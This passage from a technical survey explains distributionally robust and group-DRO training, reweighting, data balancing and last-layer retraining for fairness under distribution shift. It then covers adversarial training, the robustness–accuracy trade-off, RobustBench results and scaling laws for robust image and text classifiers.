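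Groups that start out equal may not stay equal. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a service that must give all its users the same number. Half of them want −1 and half want 1, and the loss is the squared distance from what they want. The average loss is lowest at 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. If the second group's share rises to 51%, the best number moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. If each group keeps a fraction exp(−loss) of its users, the second group's lead grows by about 10% in the next round and keeps growing after that.

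The team also simulated two groups of equal size. One linear rule could classify both accurately, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Logistic regression trained by ERM was at first about equally accurate on both groups. On most runs, random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, which caused accuracy on the other to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO kept accuracy at about 80%.

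### A bound for groups that nobody has labelled

Online services often don't know which groups their users belong to, so Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that every group makes up at least some share a of the users. They use DRO, which minimises the largest average loss that any reweighting of the data can produce, as long as the reweighting is not too extreme. Its *chi-squared divergence* from the original data must be at most r. If each example gets a weight w, and the weights average 1, this divergence is the average of (w − 1)².

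This protects unlabelled groups because the permitted reweightings include ones that leave only a single group in the data. If a group makes up a tenth of the users, giving its members a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of zero does this. The divergence is then 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1², or 9. Hashimoto and colleagues set the limit r to (1/a − 1)², which is 81 when a is a tenth, so this reweighting is well within the limit, as is the corresponding one for any larger group. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of every group of that size or more, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on all their losses.

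In training, the engineer chooses a threshold η, subtracts it from each loss, sets negative results to zero, and minimises the average of the squares. With η = 1, a loss of 0.5 contributes nothing, a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25 and a loss of 3 contributes 4. Like conditional value-at-risk, this method ignores examples the model already handles well. It needs no group labels and works with gradient descent.

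But this upper bound can be far above the true group losses. Under the 0/1 loss, a reweighting with r = 81 can put all the weight on the bank's wrong decisions. The worst-case loss is then 100% for both model 1 and model 2, so it can't be used to choose between them. The bound is tightest when losses vary much more between groups than within them. It is loose when a well-served group contains a few people with very large losses, because DRO then puts most of the weight on those people. Mislabelled records can also receive extra weight, as they can with tilted risk.

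Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African-American English and Standard American English. On each of five mixtures of the two dialects, they trained a simple model that predicts a word from the one before it, once with ERM and once with DRO. They then paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each using one of the ten systems, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and state whether they would keep using it.

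The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. With DRO in place of ERM, median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only slightly for the majority. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody observed users leaving, and the researchers assigned a dialect to each worker instead of recruiting people who wrote in it. Comments also suggested that satisfaction depended on more than the loss, since people valued correct completions of slang more than those of common words.

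Hashimoto and colleagues consider DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it gives extra weight to may not be those whom society has historically treated badly. A bank that knows its applicants' groups can protect those groups directly.

### Group DRO and the need for strong regularisation

*Group DRO* minimises the worst-group loss for groups that the engineer has defined and labelled in the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group, with all of them equal at the start, and repeats three steps:

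1. Measure the loss in each group, in practice on a small random batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After one round, their weights move from 0.50 each to about 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be about 0.27 and 0.73. As the model improves on the second group, the losses get closer and the weights change more slowly. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest attainable one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T steps, but they offer no such proof for neural networks.

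The team used group DRO against *spurious correlations*, patterns that predict the label in most training examples but don't always hold. They built the Waterbirds data set by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model must recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can use signs of gender as a shortcut.

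The team trained the same type of image network, ResNet-50, with ERM and with group DRO. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Data set and regularisation | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
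| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Under standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The networks trained with and without it both classified nearly every training image correctly, including those of blond men. With every training loss close to zero, the average loss and the worst group's loss were too, so there was nothing left for group DRO to improve. Both networks failed on new images of blond men because they had memorised the ones in the training set.

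To prevent memorisation, Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on the network's squared weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or used *early stopping*, which ends training before the network fits every example. In both cases the network must get some training images wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst training group was 36% under ERM and 98% under group DRO. Most of this gain carried over to the test images.

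Group DRO still overfits small groups more than large ones. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1 point lower for the largest. The team therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group. At C = 2, the best value they found on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

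A simpler method is to fix the group weights in advance, such as by giving every group the same total weight. As with constraints, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO when the losses are convex, but such weights may not exist for neural networks. In the team's tests, equal weights came close to group DRO on the two image tasks. They did worse than even ERM on MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In that dataset, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

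### Why weights lose their effect in large models

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain mathematically why group weights can have no lasting effect. Their argument covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples, including fixed group weights, group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

If a linear model has two weights and one training example, with features (1, 1) and label 2, any weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Gradient descent starting at (0, 0) changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because both features are 1, so it ends at (1, 1). Multiplying the example's loss by 10 makes the steps longer but doesn't change their direction, so training still ends at (1, 1).

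The same happens with many examples if the model has more weights than there are examples and no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. Each gradient step adds multiples of the examples' features to the model's weights, so training can reach only one solution that fits all the examples, and that solution doesn't depend on how much each example counts. Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model of 784 weights on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, equal group weights and group DRO all converged to the same model.

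They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks trained on squared loss, provided that the examples' weights settle at positive values, the steps are small and training continues indefinitely. For linear classifiers trained on logarithmic loss, the model's weights grow without limit, but its decision boundary approaches the one that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples, which doesn't depend on the examples' weights either. A small complexity penalty barely helps, since the reweighted model stays close to the ERM model as long as it fits the training data almost perfectly. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that the penalty had to be strong enough to lower training accuracy.

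Real networks are not infinitely wide, and engineers stop training them at some point. On Waterbirds, group DRO already led by 17 points under standard settings, so the theorem explains a tendency without predicting every case. Besides stronger regularisation, the theorem suggests other remedies, and Zhai and colleagues mention collecting more data, starting from a network already trained on a large data set, and changing the loss to keep the decision boundary further from small groups.

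### Balanced data and a retrained last layer

Deleting examples can change the final model even where reweighting them can't, because training no longer has to fit the deleted ones. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021) randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest, then trained by ordinary ERM. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as batch size and penalty strength, and ran each combination five times.

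Worst-group accuracy, averaged over four data sets, was 73.5% for ERM on the full data, 78.8% for ERM on balanced data and 80.5% for group DRO. Training on balanced data took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. It also depended much less on regularisation, losing 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy when limited to weak regularisation, while group DRO lost 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for linear classifiers, balancing can lower the worst group's error when the data contain many extreme values.

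Group DRO still did clearly better on MultiNLI, with a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, against 68.9% for balanced data. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the misleading words, so a model must learn many other patterns to do well. Balancing discards more than 95% of the pairs to remove a fairly minor shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can correct the shortcut without discarding data.

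In the same experiments, the way settings were chosen affected worst-group accuracy more than the choice between ERM and group DRO. All the figures above come from settings that did best for the worst group on validation data, and choosing them this way requires group labels. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about 15 points for both methods, while replacing ERM with group DRO raised it by only 7 points. An organisation that can afford to label only a few examples by group would therefore do better to spend its money on labelling the validation set.

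Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, offer an explanation for ERM's failures that also doesn't require changing most of the training process. A neural network's early layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer classifies the image using a weighted sum of them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. On ordinary test images, it classified only 38% of the worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the figure rose to 94%, close to that of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

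Their remedy is to keep the ERM network's early layers and replace the last layer with one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Training the new layer is an ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes. The table compares worst-group test accuracy in the three studies.

| Method | Study | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
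| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| ERM on balanced data | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| ERM with a retrained last layer | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

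In 2019 group DRO appeared to beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, even after tuning. In the later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the differences were 2 and 7 points. A careful search for good settings therefore removes much of the original advantage on these two data sets. On MultiNLI, group DRO still leads ERM by about 10 points and a retrained last layer by about 3. All these experiments used ResNet-50 or the language model BERT, which are small by current standards, so the exact accuracies are a poor guide to how the methods would perform in a model built today.

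Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to read, in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer could not recover good accuracy from the network's features, but it could when the digit was misleading in 1% of the images. The team also describes later work in which features from ERM were about as useful as those from group DRO on several data sets.

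Last-layer retraining has been less successful on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that it can raise the worst group's accuracy there, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has stopped relying on them.

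Together, these studies suggest that an engineer can often keep the training objective and instead change the data, the last layer or how they choose between models. The engineer still has to decide which groups matter and label at least some examples by group.

### Shifts to environments that the data do not contain

Minimising the worst group's loss protects against changes in the mix of known groups. A bank that opens branches in another country faces a different problem, because the new applicants may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. Researchers call this problem *domain generalisation*.

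In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, a training objective for models that will be used in new environments. The engineer divides the training data by environment, such as region or hospital, and adds a penalty that is large when the best final layer differs between environments. If income predicts repayment the same way in every region but postcode does not, the penalty should make the model rely more on income. The hope is that a relation that holds in all the known regions will also hold in a new one.

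Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and rival methods with ERM under the same conditions. Zhai and colleagues cite that comparison and WILDS, a larger collection of real-world shifts, as evidence that in most cases none of the methods designed for distribution shift improved on ERM. Early stopping didn't change this. The results only compare ERM with alternatives tested by 2021, so they don't show that ERM copes well with new environments.

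In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift depended on the kind of shift. So even if special objectives add little, an engineer can only sometimes reasonably expect the model with the highest ordinary accuracy to do best under shift as well.

Average and worst-group accuracy can also move together under one training method but not across several. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM networks on Waterbirds, and both accuracies fell, from 97% average and 60% worst-group under standard settings to 94% and 7% with early stopping. Group DRO with early stopping had a similar average accuracy, 93%, but a worst-group accuracy of 86%. Someone choosing by average accuracy alone would have rejected this network, although it was by far the most accurate on waterbirds on land.

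Changing the training data can make a model less accurate on ordinary examples but more accurate in a new environment. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with one trained on copies with the natural textures removed. The second network was less accurate on ordinary photographs (60% against 76%) but more accurate on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings, cartoons and other renditions (27% against 24%). Ordinary accuracy is most likely to be a poor guide to accuracy in a new environment when it depends on a shortcut, such as texture or background, that the new environment removes. An engineer who suspects such a shortcut should therefore test on examples without it.

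### How much should the worst group count?

Hashimoto and colleagues defend minimising the worst group's loss by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. This gives minorities a reason to accept the arrangement, much as it gives users a reason to stay with a service. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, restates Rawls's thought experiment as a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent decides which of its inhabitants the designer will become. The opponent will always pick the worst-off person, so the designer does best by improving that person's position.

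Critics such as the economist John Harsanyi object that this is extremely cautious. The maximum depends only on the worst-off group's loss, so minimising it allows any increase in the other groups' losses in exchange for the smallest reduction in that group's. Suppose the bank could also choose a model 5, with an error rate of 7.9% in both groups. Minimising the worst-group loss would select model 5 over model 2, even though, among 10,000 applicants, it makes only one fewer error in the smaller group and 261 more in the larger group.

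Cousins examines objectives between the two extremes. One family is the *power mean*, which raises each group's loss to a power p, takes the average weighted by group size and then takes the p-th root. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. The bank could also average the two error rates with equal weight for each group:

| Objective | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 5 | Selected |
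|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over applicants | 4.8% | 5.3% | 7.9% | Model 1 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 9.7% | 5.4% | 7.9% | Model 2 |
| Equal weight per group | 16.0% | 6.5% | 7.9% | Model 2 |
| Worst group | 30.0% | 8.0% | 7.9% | Model 5 |

The power mean gives a group more weight the higher its loss, but never gives the worst group absolute priority. Someone still has to choose p, as with the weight on a penalty. Most people would probably choose model 2 in this example, but the mathematics alone doesn't determine that choice.

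Concentrating on the worst group can also fail when that group is hard for every available model. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, studied images with increasing levels of noise and other corruption, and treated each level as a group. They tested a method that combines ERM with extra weight on the worst-performing levels. The method had already done well in large networks, which can fit every training image, so little difference remains between easy and hard ones. In a much smaller network, the method's accuracy, averaged equally over the levels, dropped sharply.

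Holland and Hamada instead magnify the largest losses, then penalise losses that lie far from a chosen target. Their method needs no labels for the level of corruption, and in the small network it did better than the others they tested. However, the best way to magnify the losses differed with the size of the network, and they have no theory yet for choosing it.

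## What does training against adversarial inputs add, and what does it cost?

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. *Adversarial training* applies the same idea to single inputs by minimising the largest loss that a small change to each input could cause. The need for it is clearest in image recognition. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of robustness, lists an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. When researchers alter each image to make the network misclassify it, by amounts people barely notice, the network classifies none correctly.

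### Why a low average loss does not prevent this

A camera almost never produces an image altered in just the way that misleads a particular model, so such images add practically nothing to the average loss.

Adversarial inputs exist because an image contains many numbers, and tiny changes to all of them add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In the usual test, each number can change by at most ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Suppose a linear model gives every number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves by ε in the harmful direction, the model's score shifts by 0.96, which is enough to overturn a score of 0.9. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is below 0.02, so testing a model on images with random noise does not reveal the weakness.

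Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why training produces models that depend on such small patterns. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is

- useful if E[y × f(x)] is above zero
- robustly useful if E[the smallest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ] is also above zero.

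A *fragile feature* (the team's term is "non-robust") predicts the label on ordinary inputs but not on adversarially altered ones. ERM selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it favours a faint texture as much as a tail or ears if the texture predicts equally well. Networks trained separately on similar data probably learn similar fragile features, which would explain why an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others.

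The team tested this account with two altered versions of CIFAR-10. For the first, they replaced each training image with an unrelated one, adjusting its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last-layer features matched those for the original. The replacements thus contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them by plain ERM was accurate on the original test images and kept much of its accuracy when those images were adversarially altered. Training on the second version, made the same way with an ordinary network's features, produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness.

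For the second version, they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog to a person but was now labelled "cat". A network trained on these images still did well on the original test set. Only fragile features could have linked the images to their new labels, so those features must carry real information about the classes.

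The first experiment also shows that an engineer can get some robustness by changing the data but not the objective, although producing those data required an adversarially trained network.

### Rival explanations

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are generally useful, because a network should also be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples have other causes, and cite some by Nakkiran that use no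 fragile features. They claim that useful fragile features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% probability, which they sample by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network reaches that threshold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, a photograph of anything else must lie close to one of them.

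In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. This supports the direction of the predicted effect but not its size, since a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of only 3. A comparison of 18 networks gives better evidence, because those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. Even the most robust network accepted far more varied images than people would. The correlation does not establish that shrinking the sets would cause robustness. Both explanations, however, imply that ERM on ordinary data does not train a model to reject these images.

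### The robust objective and the linear case

The robust objective puts a maximum inside the expected loss:

minimise E[ max loss(h(X + δ), Y) ],

where the maximum runs over every change δ that moves each input value by at most ε. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary risk.

For a linear model the maximum has an exact formula. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. The *margin*, m = y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is right. A change δ turns the margin into

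m + y(w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d).

Each product can be chosen separately. The most harmful choice for input i moves it by ε against the sign of y × wᵢ, which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. The lowest possible margin is therefore

m − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The usual losses rise as the margin falls, so the largest loss occurs at the smallest margin, m − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the logarithmic loss, the largest loss is ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)).

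Robustness thus acts as a penalty on large weights, but the penalty is inside the loss, so its effect depends on the model's margins. A penalty λ‖w‖₁ added outside the loss is the same whatever the margins are. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 1. The robust objective then raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97 for an example with a margin of 0.5, but by only 0.004 for one with a margin of 6. Once a model classifies every example correctly by a large margin, the robust objective hardly penalises its weights.

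### How adversarial training works

A neural network has no such formula, so the engineer must search for a harmful change during training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combine the search with ordinary gradient descent:

1. Take a small random batch of training examples.
2. For each one, search within the permitted limit for the change that raises the loss most. The search uses the same gradients as training, but adjusts the input and leaves the model's weights alone.
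3. Replace each input with its altered version and keep the correct label.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the altered batch, then repeat with a new one.

Changing the weights in step 4 may also change which input is worst, so the step might not lower the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient calculated at the worst input still gives a direction that reduces this maximum. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in a real network, where the search may miss the worst input, but Madry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

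This loop trains only on altered inputs. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed *TRADES*, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds a weighted stability term:

minimise the average of [ loss(h(x), y) + β × max D(h(x), h(x + δ)) ].

D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move when the input changes. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂, … before the change and q₁, q₂, … after it, D is p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …, which is zero when nothing moves. The number β is a fixed penalty weight. Suppose there are two classes, and an engineer compares two models on one image:

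| | Probability of the right class | After the worst change | Ordinary loss | Stability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 90% | 60% | 0.105 | 0.226 |
| Stable model | 80% | 75% | 0.223 | 0.007 |

ERM selects the confident model, while TRADES selects the stable one if β is above about 0.54. The robust objective also selects the stable model, because its largest loss is lower (0.29 versus 0.51). The stability term does not use the label y, so an engineer can also calculate it on unlabelled images.

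In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), raising a trade-off parameter similar to β improved performance on adversarial inputs and reduced it on ordinary inputs, for two network architectures on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues split a model's errors under attack into images it already gets wrong and images it gets right until somebody alters them. On RobustBench, Madry and colleagues' network gets 12.9% of images wrong without an attack and another 43.1% wrong only under attack. For the TRADES network, which has the same architecture, the figures are 15.1% and 31.8%. Out of every hundred images, it therefore gets about two more wrong without an attack, but an attack turns about eleven fewer correct answers into errors.

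### Must robustness reduce accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no method can avoid the conflict. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose that:

- the strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest
- each of 10,000 weak features is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0.03 × y.

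A single weak feature gives the right label 51% of the time, but the average of the weak features gives it 99.87% of the time, so ERM relies on them. An attacker who changes each weak feature by 0.06 can move its mean from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, after which the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The same change cannot reverse the strong feature, so a model that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

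Intermediate models face the same conflict. After the attack, most examples of class −1 have a strong feature of −1 and weak features that look like class +1. The same combination occurs without any attack in the 5% of class +1 examples whose strong feature is misleading. A model that labels these examples correctly must mislabel the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a model with an ordinary error rate of e has an accuracy of at most 19e under attack. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore limited to 19% under attack. More data would not raise this limit, because it follows from the distribution the data come from.

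The proof shows that such a conflict is possible, but photographs may not resemble this example. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe problems in which a single model is best on both measures, yet training on altered copies of a limited sample still reduces ordinary accuracy. More data, including unlabelled data, narrows the gap. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes in standard data sets differ by more than twice the permitted change, so a model could in principle classify all of those images and their permitted alterations correctly. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that fail to find such a model.

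A comparison on RobustBench supports the argument about data. In 2020, researchers trained the same architecture with and without additional images. The additional images raised the network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 85.29% to 91.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 65.87%. If the conflict between accuracy and robustness were purely a property of the distribution, raising one should have lowered the other. Even with the additional images, however, the network was less accurate on ordinary images than one trained without adversarial inputs.

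### Results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench measures robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. Researchers had previously tested their own defences in different ways. In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue for a common test on the grounds that AutoAttack was more demanding than the original evaluation for almost every defence. The table shows leaderboard accuracy when each input value can change by at most about 8/255.

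| Model | Extra training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues' loop | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best of 2020 | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2021 | yes | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best of 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

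Both columns have improved since TRADES, so the trade-off is not fixed. Much of the improvement came with larger networks and far more data, including images generated by other models. As of April 2026, the leaderboard contained no models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 record still stood.

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true accuracy under attack, because a better search may find harmful changes that AutoAttack missed. One method appeared to set a new record of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Another method's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Some researchers instead train networks whose robustness they can prove mathematically. The one on this leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% under attack, but classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

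Engineers can also combine models after training. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one without retraining either. Its accuracy is 95.19% on ordinary images and 69.71% under attack. Compared with the record for robustness, that is four points lower under attack and 1.5 points higher on ordinary images.

The gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack is wider for harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model listed by RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of images ordinarily and 42.66% under attack.

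### How large is the loss of accuracy?

Papers on robustness usually compare a new model with earlier robust ones, so readers do not see what ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks in four tests. The table gives two average shortfalls in ordinary accuracy. The first is for robust models against an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, where one had a published result. The second is for the ten most robust models against the best ordinary network of any kind.

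| Test | Shortfall, same architecture | Number of models compared | Shortfall of the ten most robust, against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value limited | 7.9 points | 41 | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change limited | 4.0 points | 9 | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value limited | 14.0 points | 10 | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, each value limited | 8.5 points | 30 | 13.1 points |

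The comparison by architecture is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy on unattacked images. It is still rough, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published work with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra data. The comparison with the best ordinary network matters more to someone choosing a model. That network classifies about 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the most robust model of 2024 makes more than twelve times as many errors on unattacked images.

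Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attack always defeats an ordinary network, and the robust model of 2024 resists it 73.71% of the time. The robust model then makes fewer total errors than the leaderboard's ordinary network once about 1.5% of inputs are attacks, and fewer than the best ordinary network above about 7%. The share of attacks among a spam filter's inputs could easily exceed both thresholds, while a program that sorts a family's holiday photographs would probably never reach either. The thresholds are lower if an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one.

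### Training cost and the limits of scale

Small robust models don't take long to train. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), adversarial training took at most about two hours on CIFAR-10 and between one and four days on ImageNet. The most robust models need much more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues put the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary step. Their best network, which leads the table, only sorts thumbnail images into ten classes, but training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is at least a fortieth of the roughly 4 × 10²² operations that, by the team's rule of thumb, it took to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, a general language model.

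To find out whether greater scale would solve the problem, the team trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula for the loss:

A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results (β here is not the TRADES weight). The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while E remains. The formula helped the team use computation more efficiently. One of their networks, with 79 million weights, took the same amount of computation to train as the previous record holder, which had 267 million, and beat it by about one point.

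The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. This extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks on one data set, so it is at best a rough indication. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) fits a simpler rule, in which accuracy under attack rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Under that rule accuracy does not level off, but each additional percentage point requires multiplying the computation by the same factor.

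The predicted ceiling may be partly due to the test images. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, and the language model GPT-4, tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that the best network had misclassified. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some clearly showed a different one. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This weakens the argument that images of different classes are too far apart for robustness and accuracy to conflict, because a change within the limit can alter what people see. With the 727 images removed, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. The comparison favours people, because nobody had designed the changes to mislead them. It also relies on a very small sample of three researchers.

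The results on scale are more favourable for text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to protect classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The target was to reduce a strong attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs on a spam-detection task reached it. The computation required grew with model size raised to the power of about 0.6, so a model ten times as large needed roughly four times as much. The estimated exponents for two other tasks were lower, at 0.35 and 0.40, though the widest interval for the 0.35 estimate includes zero.

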